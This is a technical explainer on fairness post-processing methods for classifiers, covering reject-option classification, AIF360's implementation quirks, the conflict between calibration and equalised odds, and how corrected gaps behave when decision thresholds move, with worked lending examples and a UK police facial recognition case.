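The name "reject-option classification" is misleading because a reject option normally lets a system decline to decide. *Two Machine Learning Models to Economize Glaucoma Screening Programs* describes a medical example in which patients whose estimated risk lies between two cut-offs get no prediction, and recommends that they join a screening programme. Kamiran and colleagues use the idea only to find uncertain cases. Their method discards the model's label for those cases and assigns a new one by group, so everyone gets a decision and no case goes to a human reviewer.

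Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with Abstention but Without Disparities*, developed a method that actually abstains. It returns yes, no or no decision. The user sets the share of each group that the method must classify, for instance according to how many reviewers are available. The method then seeks the most accurate rule that gives equal approval rates across groups among the people it classifies. The band of scores without a decision can differ in centre and width between groups, and setting it requires scores and group labels but no outcomes.

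Abstaining can avoid much of the accuracy loss. On a German credit dataset, leaving 1% of people undecided was enough to keep the original model's accuracy while making approval rates much more equal. The dataset has only 1,000 people, with a fifth set aside for testing, and the results varied considerably between runs.

The guarantee covers only the automatic decisions. Suppose the program classifies 90 of 100 men and 90 of 100 women and approves 45 in each group. If reviewers then approve eight of the ten remaining men and two of the ten remaining women, 53 men and 47 women are approved in total. Schreuder and Chzhen warn users not to overlook their assumption that somebody will handle the undecided cases accurately and fairly. If the bias hypothesis is right, this assumption is doubtful, because borderline cases are where human decision-makers are likely to discriminate.

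### When no width gives equal acceptance

Suppose four women score 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70, and four men score 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80. At a common threshold of 0.5, two women and three men get a yes. The table shows how these decisions change as the critical region around 0.5 widens, with women as the deprived group.

| θ | Women with a yes | Men with a yes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to just below 0.55 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 25 points in favour of men |
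| 0.55 to just below 0.65 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 25 points in favour of women |
| 0.65 to just below 0.80 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 75 points in favour of women |
| 0.80 or more | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 100 points in favour of women |

No value of θ gives equal acceptance rates. The woman at 0.45 and the man at 0.55 are equally far from 0.5, so they enter the region together. Accepting her and rejecting him each shift the gap between the rates by 25 points, so the gap changes by 50 points at once and passes zero without stopping there.

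Moving the centre of the region to 0.55 solves the problem. With a margin of 0.05 on either side, the region runs from 0.50 to 0.60 and contains only the woman and the man who score 0.55. She gets a yes and he gets a no, so two of the four people in each group get a yes. The implied costs are no longer symmetric between the groups, because both errors count equally for women, while for men a wrong yes counts 1.5 times as much as a wrong no.

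In general, a centre c and a margin m give the deprived group a threshold of c − m and the other group a threshold of c + m. Varying c and m can produce any pair of thresholds in which the deprived group's is not the higher. In the earlier lending example, a centre of 0.4 and a margin of 0.1 reproduce the equal-opportunity rule, with thresholds of 0.3 for group 2 and 0.5 for group 1. Once the centre can move, reject-option classification is therefore the same as setting a threshold for each group without a lottery, so it often can't reach equalised odds.

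The example is extreme because each group has only four scores. With many different scores, the gap changes in small steps as θ changes, and some θ will nearly close it even with a centre of 0.5. The centre then matters mainly for accuracy and for how many people get a yes in total.

### How AIF360 searches

More than one rule can give the groups equal acceptance. In the example, a common threshold of 0.68 with no critical region gives one yes in each group, and a centre of 0.45 with a margin of 0.03 gives three in each. A program needs another objective to choose between them.

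AIF360 tries 100 thresholds as the centre and, for each one, 50 margins ranging from zero to the distance between the threshold and the nearer end of the scale. By default, it keeps the combinations that bring the groups' approval rates within five percentage points of each other and picks the one with the highest balanced accuracy. If several tie, it takes the first one it tried. In the parameter names, "ROC" stands for reject-option classification, not the ROC curve.

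Balanced accuracy is another reason to search over centres. It gives people with the positive outcome and people without it equal total weight, however rare either is, so the best single threshold for a calibrated score is the overall base rate. If 24% of people have the positive outcome, that threshold is 0.24, well below 0.5. Balanced accuracy also doesn't account for a lender's actual costs.

In the lending example, the useful pair of thresholds that comes closest to parity still leaves a gap of five points. If a user narrowed the bounds to four points, the only rules left would approve everyone or no one. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50%, and the program would return the one that approves everyone because it tries the lowest threshold first.

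Two details of the code can also affect results:

- The region includes a score exactly at its upper edge but not one exactly at its lower edge. In the worked example, a centre of 0.5 and a margin of 0.05 would therefore leave the woman at 0.45 with a no, and each group would have two acceptances. The original rule includes both edges and gives three women and two men a yes. The default list of thresholds happens not to contain 0.5.
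- If no rule satisfies the bounds, the program issues a warning and takes the rule with the lowest value of the gap, not the value nearest to zero. It calculates the gap as the deprived group's rate minus the favoured group's, so this is the rule that treats the deprived group worst. The default bounds rarely lead to this, because a threshold that almost nobody passes leaves almost no gap.

Arévalo and Oliva's comparison of fairness methods lists reject-option classification as having no theoretical guarantees. AIF360's bounds apply only to the sample used in the search.

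### What the rule equalises

Kamiran, Karim and Zhang designed the method for demographic parity, and AIF360 uses the gap in approval rates as its default fairness metric. Users can instead choose the gap in true positive rates, or the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The group-based relabelling stays the same, but the search selects a different centre and margin. In the lending example, a search using the gap in true positive rates would select the equal-opportunity rule, which has a balanced accuracy of 67.5%.

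The average of the TPR and FPR gaps is a poor substitute for equalised odds, because opposite gaps cancel. If the deprived group's TPR is ten points lower than the other group's and its FPR is ten points higher, the average is zero, although both error rates are higher for the deprived group.

Demographic parity also ignores legitimate reasons for a gap. Suppose a university's medical course accepts 20% of applicants of either sex and its computing course accepts 60%. If three quarters of the women apply for medicine and three quarters of the men for computing, with the rest applying for the other course, the university accepts 30% of women and 50% of men. Kamiran and colleagues would call this 20-point gap explained, and they measure any unexplained gap separately. They report that raising θ removes the unexplained gap first. A user who accepts the explanation should stop raising θ at that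 point, but a search for equal acceptance rates will continue until it has removed the explained gap too.

Parity can also hold in a model's probabilities but fail in its decisions. Suppose every woman scores 0.6, while half of men score 0.9 and half 0.3. Both groups average 0.6, but with a threshold of 0.5 every woman gets a yes and only half of the men do. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, tested how much this matters. They treated reject-option classification as two group thresholds, dropped the requirement that these be symmetric around 0.5, and set them once for parity in the model's probabilities and once for parity in the actual decisions.

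The table shows their results for one type of model, naive Bayes, with men and women as the groups. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Gap with no adjustment | Gap with parity in the model | Gap with parity in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census incomes) | 34.8 | 16.0 | 0.2 |
| Dutch census | 15.9 | 34.6 | 0.2 |

On the Dutch data, aiming for parity in the model more than doubled the gap. Kamishima and colleagues give two reasons for such failures. A threshold turns a probability of 51% into a definite yes, and the population as modelled differs from the real one. AIF360 checks parity on the decisions themselves, which avoids both problems on the data used for the check.

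Reject-option classification can also change how many people get a positive decision. In the Adult data, 23.5% of people had the positive outcome, but the most accurate rule with parity in decisions gave a positive decision to only 16.2%. Keeping the share at 23.5% reduced accuracy from 83.7% to 82.5%. A university with a fixed number of places would have to accept such a loss.

### The original experiments

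Kamiran, Karim and Zhang ran their 2012 experiments on two standard datasets, Adult and Communities and Crime. They used ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the rest until every tenth had served as the test set. As they raised θ from 0.5 to 0.95, the gap between the groups shrank, coming close to zero at around 0.9.

The 2018 version added Dutch census data and compared the best accuracy that different methods reached with the gap held to five points.

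| Dataset | Gap in the data (points) | Reject-option methods | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, by race | 43.1 | 77% | 67% |
| Dutch census of 2001, by sex | 29.9 | 79.2% | 78.1% |
| Adult, by sex | 19.5 | 84.8% | 84.5% |

Only the first difference is large, and each figure for the new approach is the best of several variants. The results show that a simple change to the outputs could match the methods of the time that altered the data or the training, but they provide little evidence of how the approach compares with current methods.

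One variant uses several models instead of probabilities. If the models disagree enough about a person, the rule assigns the label by group; otherwise, it assigns the majority label. In the strictest version, any disagreement is enough. The more the models differ, the more decisions the rule changes. On Communities and Crime, two very different models disagreed about 37% of cases, and relabelling those cases eliminated the gap. This variant works with models that output only yes or no, but the user controls the gap indirectly, by choosing the models.

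### Deciding which group is deprived

Reject-option classification requires someone to specify which group is deprived, and a poor choice can widen the gap. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested it with θ = 0.6 on records from a college in Ontario. Their model predicted which new students would complete their programmes, so that advisers could contact the others. The code labelled the smallest group as deprived. When they compared domestic and international students, it therefore labelled international students as deprived, although the model already gave them more favourable predictions.

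The share of international students predicted to succeed rose from 91.6% to 92.1%, while the share of domestic students fell from 75.6% to 71.3%. The gap grew from 16 points to almost 21. When McConvey and colleagues chose the deprived group by its actual rate instead of its size, the correction favoured domestic students and the gap fell below its original size.

How much a group gains or loses also depends on how many of its members score near the threshold. The rule treated both domestic students and students under 25 as favoured, and each group lost more than four points. International students gained only half a point, because few of them scored just below 0.5.

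The division into deprived and favoured groups becomes awkward when there are more than two groups. In the comparison by gender, the smallest group was the 42 students in the test data whose gender was recorded as unknown. The rule treated them as deprived and both women and men as favoured. Men already received favourable predictions less often than women, and the gap grew from 10.8 to 12.1 points.

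It may even be unclear which decision is desirable. A student predicted to succeed avoids the stigma of a warning but also gets no call from an adviser. After the adjustment, the model missed 58.2% of the international students who went on to struggle, up from 56.3%.

### If bias also affects clear cases

The boundary hypothesis is still current. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe the region around the threshold as one where fairness violations are more likely. A calibrated model makes more errors per person near 0.5 than elsewhere, but a high error rate is not the same as discrimination. Some harmful errors also occur far from the threshold. In the lending example, a threshold of 0.5 excludes 20 good borrowers in group 2, and eight of them score only 0.2.

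The hypothesis follows from the assumption that bias shifts everyone's score by the same small amount. Suppose instead that an employer halves every woman's merit score and judges men fairly. A threshold of 0.5 then refuses every woman with a merit score below 1, including outstanding candidates. Reject-option classification with θ = 0.6 approves women whose biased score is at least 0.4, which means a merit score of at least 0.8, but still refuses women with merit scores between 0.5 and 0.8. Setting θ to 0.75 would approve them all, but it would also refuse men with merit scores between 0.5 and 0.75, whom the employer had judged correctly.

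This broader kind of bias can come from the choice of outcome to predict. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* discusses a tool that selects patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Black patients have less access to care, so their care costs less than that of equally sick white patients, and the tool is less likely to select them. This error can affect patients far from the cut-off as well as those near it. Predicting a more direct measure of medical need addresses the cause, whereas relabelling borderline patients leaves the faulty ranking of all the others unchanged.

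Two experiments offer indirect support for correcting biased decisions. In one, Kamiran and colleagues trained a model on the 1971 Dutch census and tested it on the 2001 census, in which the gap between men and women was less than half as large. Raising θ increased accuracy until the gap in the predictions had fallen to about 20 points. This fits the idea that the method undoes old discrimination. But women's economic position actually changed over those thirty years, so any rule that gave more women a favourable decision would probably have matched the later data better. The test also didn't compare changing decisions near the threshold with changing them elsewhere.

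Kamishima and colleagues created artificial data with both fair and biased labels, then trained a naive Bayes model on the biased labels only. Adjusting the model's group thresholds reduced its agreement with the biased labels from 96.5% to 91.1%, but raised its agreement with the fair labels from 89.1% to 92.5%. Measured accuracy can therefore fall even when predictions improve. However, they had made the fair labels independent of group, so demographic parity was the right target by design. With real data, people usually disagree about whether it is the right target.

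An organisation can look for bias in clear cases with another variant of the method, based on situation testing, which courts use to compare how a decision-maker treats similar people from different groups. For each person in the critical region, the variant finds the most similar members of the other group and gives the person the decision most of them received. Kamiran and colleagues point out that the same comparison can cover everyone, whatever their score. If many women with very low scores closely resemble men who received a favourable decision, the bias extends beyond the borderline cases, and a narrow critical region will miss much of it. The comparison depends on the recorded characteristics being fair. If an employer gave women worse appraisals for the same work, those women would look less similar to the men they should be compared with.

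## Equalising one error rate while keeping scores calibrated

Equalised-odds rules and reject-option classification both produce yes-or-no decisions. But many scores go to a person, such as a judge who reads a defendant's risk estimate, and the judge needs a score of 0.6 to mean the same risk for every defendant. Otherwise, as Pleiss and colleagues point out, the judge has a reason to consider race when interpreting the score. Their method is designed to keep scores calibrated within each group, so it can equalise only one error rate or one weighted sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates.

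### Error rates without a threshold

The method's generalised false positive rate, as mentioned earlier, is the average score of people with the negative outcome. Its generalised false negative rate is the average of 1 minus the score among people with the positive outcome. If every score is 0 or 1, these are the ordinary rates. In the lending example, they come to:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
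| Base rate | 60% | 40% |
| Generalised false positive rate | 0.49 | 0.333 |
| Generalised false negative rate | 0.327 | 0.50 |

### Why calibration and equalised odds conflict

Among 100 people with a calibrated score of 0.8, 80 have the positive outcome and 20 have the negative one. The scores of the 80 are each 0.2 too low, totalling 16, and the scores of the 20 are each 0.8 too high, also totalling 16. The two totals match at every score, because n people who score s contribute n × s × (1 − s) to each. Across all scores, both totals are 19.6 in group 1 of the lending example and 20 in group 2.

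Dividing one total by the number of people with the positive outcome and the other by the number with the negative outcome gives the two generalised rates. For a group with base rate μ, therefore,

generalised false negative rate = (1 − μ)/μ × generalised false positive rate

On a plot with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the false negative rate on the vertical, all of a group's possible calibrated scores lie on one straight line through the origin. The slope is 2/3 for group 1 and 1.5 for group 2. A perfect predictor sits at the origin. The worst calibrated score sits at the other end of the line and gives everyone the group's base rate, μ, so its false positive rate is μ and its false negative rate is 1 − μ.

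For scores, equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point on this plot. Lines with different slopes meet only at the origin, so a calibrated score can satisfy equalised odds only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had already proved this. Pleiss and colleagues supplied the geometric proof and also showed that a score close to meeting both conditions must be close to perfect.

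It may still be possible to equalise one of the two error rates, or one weighted sum of them, across groups while keeping scores calibrated. Equalising a second, different combination as well is possible only with perfect prediction.

### Withholding scores at random

The method assumes that nobody can improve either group's score with the data available, so the only way to close the gap is to make the score worse for the group with the lower error rate. The algorithm picks a random share α of that group and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because the people chosen are a random sample, so on average their rate of positive outcomes equals the base rate.

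Suppose the generalised false negative rate is 0.30 in the first group and 0.20 in the second, and the second group's base rate is 0.4. Giving everyone in the second group a score of 0.4 would raise its rate to 0.60. The required share is

α = (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.25

With a quarter of the scores withheld, the second group's rate is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.30, as intended.

The second group's generalised false positive rate also rises, from 0.133 to 0.20. Whether this widens the gap between the groups' false positive rates depends on their base rates, although Pleiss and colleagues write that equalising one error rate necessarily widens the gap in the other. If the first group's base rate is 0.2, its false positive rate is 0.075 and the gap grows from about 6 points to 12.5. If its base rate is 0.5, its false positive rate is 0.30 and the gap shrinks from about 17 points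 to 10.

### What happens at a threshold

The quarter of the second group who now score 0.4 all get a no at a threshold of 0.5 and a yes at 0.35. Suppose half of the second group originally scored 0.8 and half scored 0, which fits the figures above, and that half of the first group score 0.7 and half score 0. The table shows the resulting ordinary error rates.

| Threshold | First group TPR | Second group TPR, before → after | First group FPR | Second group FPR, before → after |
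|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 100% | 100% → 100% | 23.1% | 16.7% → 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% → 75% | 23.1% | 16.7% → 12.5% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 100% → 75% | 0% | 16.7% → 12.5% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the adjustment widens the gap in true positive rates from 0 to 25 percentage points. At a threshold of 0.75, it narrows the gap only from 100 to 75 points.

The generalised false negative rate is the ordinary false negative rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In the first group, the ordinary rate is zero up to a threshold of 0.7 and 100% after that, which averages 0.30. In the adjusted second group, it is zero up to 0.4, 25% from there to 0.8 and 100% after that, which also averages 0.30. The method equalises the averages, but a user makes decisions at one threshold, where the rates can be far apart.

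### How AIF360 turns the scores into decisions

In the code from IBM (2018), the AIF360 program works in two steps. The first uses the generalised rates to compute the share of scores to withhold, and takes no threshold. The second withholds that share at random, then gives a yes to everyone whose score is at or above a threshold, which is 0.5 by default. The current AIF360 documentation describes the same steps. With the default threshold, people whose scores are withheld get a yes if their group's base rate is at least 50%, and a no otherwise.

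AIF360 also has a version in the style of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. Its function for predicting labels has no threshold setting, so a user who wants a particular threshold has to get the adjusted probabilities from a separate function and apply the threshold to them.

The problem is worse when no share between 0 and 1 can close the gap. In the lending example, group 2's generalised false negative rate is 0.50, but giving everyone in group 1 the base rate of 0.6 as their score would raise that group's rate only to 0.40. The formula for α gives 2.36. The program neither caps α nor issues a warning, so everyone in group 1 gets a score of 0.6. At the default threshold of 0.5, the bank then approves all 100 people in group 1, up from 65, and still approves 30 in group 2. The gap in true positive rates grows from 30 points to 50.

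The program's default setting has the same effect. It equalises a weighted sum of the two rates, but multiplies both by the share of the group with the negative outcome. To give the expected error per person, it would need to multiply the false negative rate by the base rate instead. With that change, the share in the lending example would be one in eleven. Anyone using the program should therefore check that α is below 1 and compare the groups' actual decisions.

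### Three experiments

Pleiss and colleagues tested the method on three prediction tasks, choosing the error that seemed most harmful in each. They also applied the method of Hardt and colleagues, which at least approximately matched both error rates in all three tasks but lost calibration.

The first task was to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. The aim was to equalise generalised false negative rates for men and women, since a recruiter might otherwise underestimate women's salaries. Withholding some of the men's scores achieved this and kept the scores calibrated, but it widened the gap in false positive rates and increased overall error.

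The second dataset covered heart disease in 906 adults, with middle-aged people and seniors as the groups. A missed case delays treatment and a false alarm leads to unnecessary care, so the cost function counted both, giving a false negative three times the weight of a false positive. The two groups' costs were almost equal from the start, so the method had little to change. This was the only experiment in which it seemed viable. Groups with equal total costs can still have different error rates. In the lending example, withholding the scores of one in eleven people in group 1 makes the sum of the two generalised error rates 0.833 in both groups. Group 1 then has a false positive rate of 0.50 and a false negative rate of 0.333, while group 2 has a false positive rate of 0.333 and a false negative rate of 0.50.

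For the third task, Pleiss and colleagues tried to equalise the generalised false positive rates of COMPAS scores for black and white defendants, with reoffending as the positive outcome. The false positive rate was higher for black defendants, as ProPublica had found, so the method would have had to raise it for white defendants. But a calibrated score can't have a generalised false positive rate above the group's base rate, and even withholding every white defendant's score would not have closed the gap. The researchers conclude that the most meaningful remedy would be a better model for black defendants, based on more data or more informative features.

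The method generally fails when the scores predict only slightly better than the base rate, because they contain little information to withhold. When it works, it reduces accuracy more if the groups' base rates differ widely.

### The authors' own objections

Pleiss and colleagues criticise their own method for achieving equality only by making predictions worse for the better-served group. They prove that any calibrated scores that equalise the chosen cost across groups have generalised error rates at least as high as their method's, so no alternative that meets both conditions avoids this problem.

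They also object to choosing at random whose information to ignore, and the same objection applies to lotteries in equalised-odds rules. If a bank ignores the scores of a quarter of a group with a base rate of 0.4, someone with a 95% chance of repaying may be refused a loan while a riskier applicant gets one. A different algorithm might spread the harm more evenly within the group, but it would not reduce the total. They advise that choosing either calibration or equal error rates may be better than settling for a weak version of both.

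The proof of optimality concerns averages of scores, so it doesn't rule out a different calibrated score that gives equal error rates at the threshold a bank or court uses.

### Equally calibrated scores, unequally reliable decisions

Some calibration is also lost when a threshold turns scores into decisions. In the lending example, the scores are calibrated in both groups, but at a common threshold of 0.5, 74% of the people approved in group 1 repay, compared with 67% in group 2. This share is the positive predictive value, and for a calibrated score it equals the average score of the people approved. Group 1 has the higher average because a larger proportion of its approved members score 0.8. The negative predictive value, the share of refused people who would have defaulted, is 66% in group 1 and 71% in group 2.

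Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, prove several limits on repairing this:

- No method works for every calibrated score. If everyone simply receives their group's base rate, the people approved in each group have that group's base rate however the bank picks them.
- A common threshold can't in general equalise the positive predictive value, unless only people with the highest possible score get a yes. A threshold of 0.7 does this in the lending example, and 80% of the people approved in either group repay.
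- Separate thresholds can equalise either the positive or the negative predictive value, with a lottery among people exactly at the threshold, provided that the same scores occur in both groups.
- Even separate thresholds can't always equalise both, and this can happen when the base rates are the same.

Predictive parity, which means equalising the positive predictive value, can also hurt the disadvantaged group. To raise group 2's predictive value to 74%, the bank would have to approve everyone who scores 0.8 but only two in nine who score 0.6. Group 2's true positive rate would fall from 50% to 27%, while group 1 would keep its more lenient threshold. Canetti and colleagues found the same pattern in the COMPAS data, where the thresholds that equalised predictive value were more lenient for white defendants. Predictive parity is therefore a poor goal if the concern is that too few good applicants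 in group 2 get loans.

A system can equalise all four measures, the two error rates and the two predictive values, among the people it decides on if it may defer some decisions. One way is to defer people at random until the remaining members of each group have the same distribution of scores. Any common threshold then gives the same error rates and predictive values for the remaining members of each group. In the lending example, the bank would have to defer 35 people in each group, including 35 of the 45 people in group 1 who score 0.8. The guarantee doesn't cover the deferred people, and the process as a whole still can't in general equalise all four measures. Canetti and colleagues suggest that the process might still count as procedurally fair if whoever decides the deferred cases never makes a mistake.

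### A calibrated score built for one threshold

Calibration and equalised odds conflict when both apply to the same output. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) require only the score to be calibrated and only the decisions to have equal error rates. The decisions come from applying one common threshold, fixed in advance, to the score.

They prove that a decision rule can come from a calibrated score and a common threshold t exactly when two conditions hold in every group. The share of people with the positive outcome must be at least t among those the rule approves and below t among those it refuses. If both hold, one such score gives each approved person the share of approved people in their group who have the positive outcome, and each refused person the corresponding share for refused people.

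The equalised-odds rule computed earlier for the lending example had an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 53.3% in both groups. It leads to these scores:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People the rule approves | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| People the rule refuses | 0.467 | 0.28 |

These scores are calibrated, and any common threshold above 0.467 and no higher than 0.64, such as 0.5, now satisfies equalised odds. At 0.65, the bank would refuse everyone in group 2, and at 0.45 it would approve everyone in group 1.

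A different threshold needs a different score, and a useful one may not exist. Let μL be the lower base rate and μH the higher. The two groups must be able to share an operating point that satisfies

TPR / FPR ≥ t/(1 − t) × (1 − μL)/μL

(1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR) > (1 − t)/t × μH/(1 − μH)

If the threshold is above both base rates or below both, a solution always exists, because giving everyone their group's base rate as a score leads the bank to refuse everyone or approve everyone. When the threshold is between the two base rates, a solution exists only if the original score is informative enough in both groups. In the lending example, the method can do better than refusing or approving everyone only at thresholds above 0.36 and up to 0.64.

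This excludes the threshold of 0.7 that suits a bank that gains $300 when a loan is repaid and loses $700 when it isn't. Under any equalised-odds rule that lends to anyone in the example, at most 64% of the people approved in group 2 repay. With a calibrated score, the bank would see this and refuse to lend to them. The earlier equalised-odds rule still made a $2,000 profit overall because gains on group 1 outweighed losses on group 2.

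Scores with only two values per group discard a lot of information, so Reich and Vijaykumar use a more refined procedure. It first finds the lowest-cost operating point that meets the conditions. It then solves a linear program for each group to reassign people's scores, partly at random, changing them as little as possible while keeping them calibrated and meeting the target rates. The threshold is the same for everyone, but the procedure adjusts scores by group, so it faces the same legal objections as separate thresholds. The positive predictive values also remain unequal, at 80% and 64% in the example above.

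On COMPAS, the procedure eliminated the gap in error rates between black and white defendants at a threshold of 0.54 and kept the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues had a different goal, equalising average scores, and had found it impossible on the same data.

Reich and Vijaykumar also simulated a lender using a US household survey. They predicted whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills, and compared people with and without education beyond secondary school. They set the cost of a default at ten times the cost of refusing a good borrower, which put the threshold at about 0.9. They equalised only the true positive rates.

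| Score | TPR, more educated | TPR, less educated | Lender's loss per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, no adjustment | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| All data, calibrated with equal TPR | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Sensitive data left out, no adjustment | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Loss is measured so that refusing one good borrower counts as 1. Keeping the score calibrated did not increase the loss, since the equal-opportunity rule of Hardt and colleagues produced the same error rates and loss. Leaving out sensitive data, a common attempt at fairness, was worse for the lender and for good borrowers in both groups.

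If the exact threshold is uncertain, the procedure can leave a gap in the scores, as the two-value score does between 0.467 and 0.64. Every threshold inside the gap then gives the same decisions. A wider gap leaves fewer operating points to choose from and makes the scores less accurate.

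## Testing the rule when the threshold moves

Each method described so far depends on numbers that a bank computes once from past cases. If the bank later moves its threshold, the same numbers apply to a different set of decisions, and the gap between the groups can return.

### Why thresholds move

Organisations often start using a model before they have settled on a threshold. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) notes that users typically adjust the threshold while they find out whether the model meets their needs. The threshold can keep moving after that because loan funds, marketing budgets and the number of fraud investigators change over time, and an organisation may learn its capacity only when it has to decide (De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues, 2025, *Decision-Centric Fairness*).

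The costs of errors change too. A bank that earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default has a threshold of 0.7. If it starts to recover more from defaulters and loses only $450 on a default, its threshold falls to 0.6.

Several users may also apply different thresholds to the same score. A court with a full jail might detain only the riskiest defendants while a neighbouring court keeps its old threshold. A credit agency sells one score to many lenders with different costs, so a correction that works at one lender's threshold may not work at another's.

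Moving a threshold changed the gap between groups in British police facial recognition searches. Officers search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, for faces that resemble a suspect's. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software suggested more incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the loss of leads, and the higher threshold lasted only until the following month.

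Later tests by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, found large differences in false positive rates between racial groups. At one of the lower settings, the rates were 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a press story in the AI Incident Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests also shows the reason for preferring a low threshold. At the setting police used, more than 99% of searches returned the right person if that person was in the database.

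The same summary describes replacement software that police can use "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new software had no statistically significant bias, without mentioning settings. The summary's claim is more careful because it covers only some thresholds. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that inspectors found in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

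The police applied one threshold to everyone and made no correction by group, so their experience shows that an uncorrected gap can depend heavily on the threshold. The effect of moving the threshold on a corrected gap depends on which parts of the correction stay the same.

### What each method keeps fixed

| Method | What the bank computes once | What happens when the threshold moves |
|---|---|---|
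| Equalised odds from yes-or-no predictions | The chance of a loan after each prediction, in each group | The same chances apply to different people |
| Equalised odds or equal opportunity from scores | One threshold per group, or two and a lottery | The bank has to decide how far to move each group's threshold |
| Reject-option classification | The centre and width of the critical region | The group thresholds stay the same distance apart, if the whole region moves |
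| Withholding scores to keep calibration | The share of one group whose scores become the base rate | The scores stay the same, but everyone with a withheld score gets the same decision |

A bank that uses reject-option classification has to move the critical region along with the threshold. Suppose women are the deprived group and the region runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If the bank leaves the region there and raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.55, no decision changes, because group membership decides every case between those two thresholds. If it raises the threshold to 0.7, it rejects a woman who scores 0.65 but still accepts one who scores 0.45.

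Withholding scores doesn't involve a threshold, so the share withheld doesn't need to be recalculated when the threshold moves. But the gap between groups at any particular threshold can still be large, as the earlier example showed.

### Old probabilities at a new threshold

In the worked example that started from yes-or-no predictions, the lender approved 20.6% of the group 0 applicants whom the software rejected, and 95.2% of the group 1 applicants whom it approved. Suppose the software's supplier now raises its threshold, so the FPR and TPR fall to 5% and 55% in group 0 and to 20% and 70% in group 1. If the lender keeps the old probabilities, the new rates are

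group 0 FPR = 0.05 + 0.206 × 0.95 = 0.246

group 0 TPR = 0.55 + 0.206 × 0.45 = 0.643

group 1 FPR = 0.952 × 0.20 = 0.190

group 1 TPR = 0.952 × 0.70 = 0.667

| | Group 0 (FPR, TPR) | Group 1 (FPR, TPR) | FPR gap (points) | TPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old threshold, no adjustment | 10%, 70% | 30%, 80% | 20 | 10 |
| Old threshold, adjusted | 28.6%, 76.2% | 28.6%, 76.2% | 0 | 0 |
| New threshold, no adjustment | 5%, 55% | 20%, 70% | 15 | 15 |
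| New threshold, old probabilities | 24.6%, 64.3% | 19.0%, 66.7% | 5.6 | 2.4 |

The outdated rule is still much better than none, since it leaves gaps of 5.6 and 2.4 points in the two rates instead of 15 points in each. But the lender now makes both kinds of mistake more often in group 0, approving a larger share of defaulters and a smaller share of good borrowers than in group 1.

The cause is the lottery among rejected applicants. With 1,000 people in group 0, half of whom repay, the stricter software rejects 700 instead of 600, so the lottery approves 144 instead of 124. The share of group 0's loans made by chance therefore rises from about a quarter to about a third, even though the policy was intended to reduce lending. To equalise the odds at the new threshold with the fewest errors, the lender would need to approve only 13.0% of group 0's rejected applicants and 87.0% of the group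 1 applicants with a predicted yes.

The gap grows if the software becomes even stricter. When it rejects everyone, the old rule approves 20.6% of group 0 and nobody in group 1, a gap of 20.6 points in both rates. Without the adjustment there would be no gap. When the software approves everyone, the old rule approves all of group 0 and 95.2% of group 1. Any rule that gives loans to some of one group's rejected applicants and none of the other's will produce such a gap at a strict enough threshold.

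IBM's equalised-odds program works from yes-or-no labels, so it can't detect a change in the threshold that produces them. A user may therefore get no warning of the problem.

### When a fixed distance between thresholds works

A bank with scores can move both group thresholds together. Suppose it sets the threshold for group 1 at t and the threshold for group 2 at t − d, and keeps the distance d fixed as t changes. Let F₁(t) be the share of good borrowers in group 1 who score t or less, and F₂(t) the same share in group 2. Each group's TPR is 1 minus this share at its own threshold, so equal opportunity requires

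1 − F₁(t) = 1 − F₂(t − d)

A fixed distance d between the two groups' thresholds preserves equal opportunity at every threshold only if F₁(t) = F₂(t − d) for every t. This means that the distribution of good borrowers' scores must have the same shape in both groups, with group 1's distribution equal to group 2's shifted up by d. Equalised odds also requires the same shift among defaulters.

An exact shift is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1 if the scores of good borrowers in both groups cover the whole scale, because it would push some scores past the end. An exact shift may exist on another scale, such as the logarithm of the odds, where thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3 are about as far apart as 0.9 and 0.79. Even if it does, a bank that kept its probability thresholds 0.2 apart would set them wrongly.

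In the lending example, thresholds of 0.5 for group 1 and 0.3 for group 2 give both groups a TPR of 80%, and the bank makes 125 loans. If the bank later has money for only 75 loans, raising both thresholds by 0.2 reduces the number to 75, but the groups' TPRs then differ by 10 percentage points.

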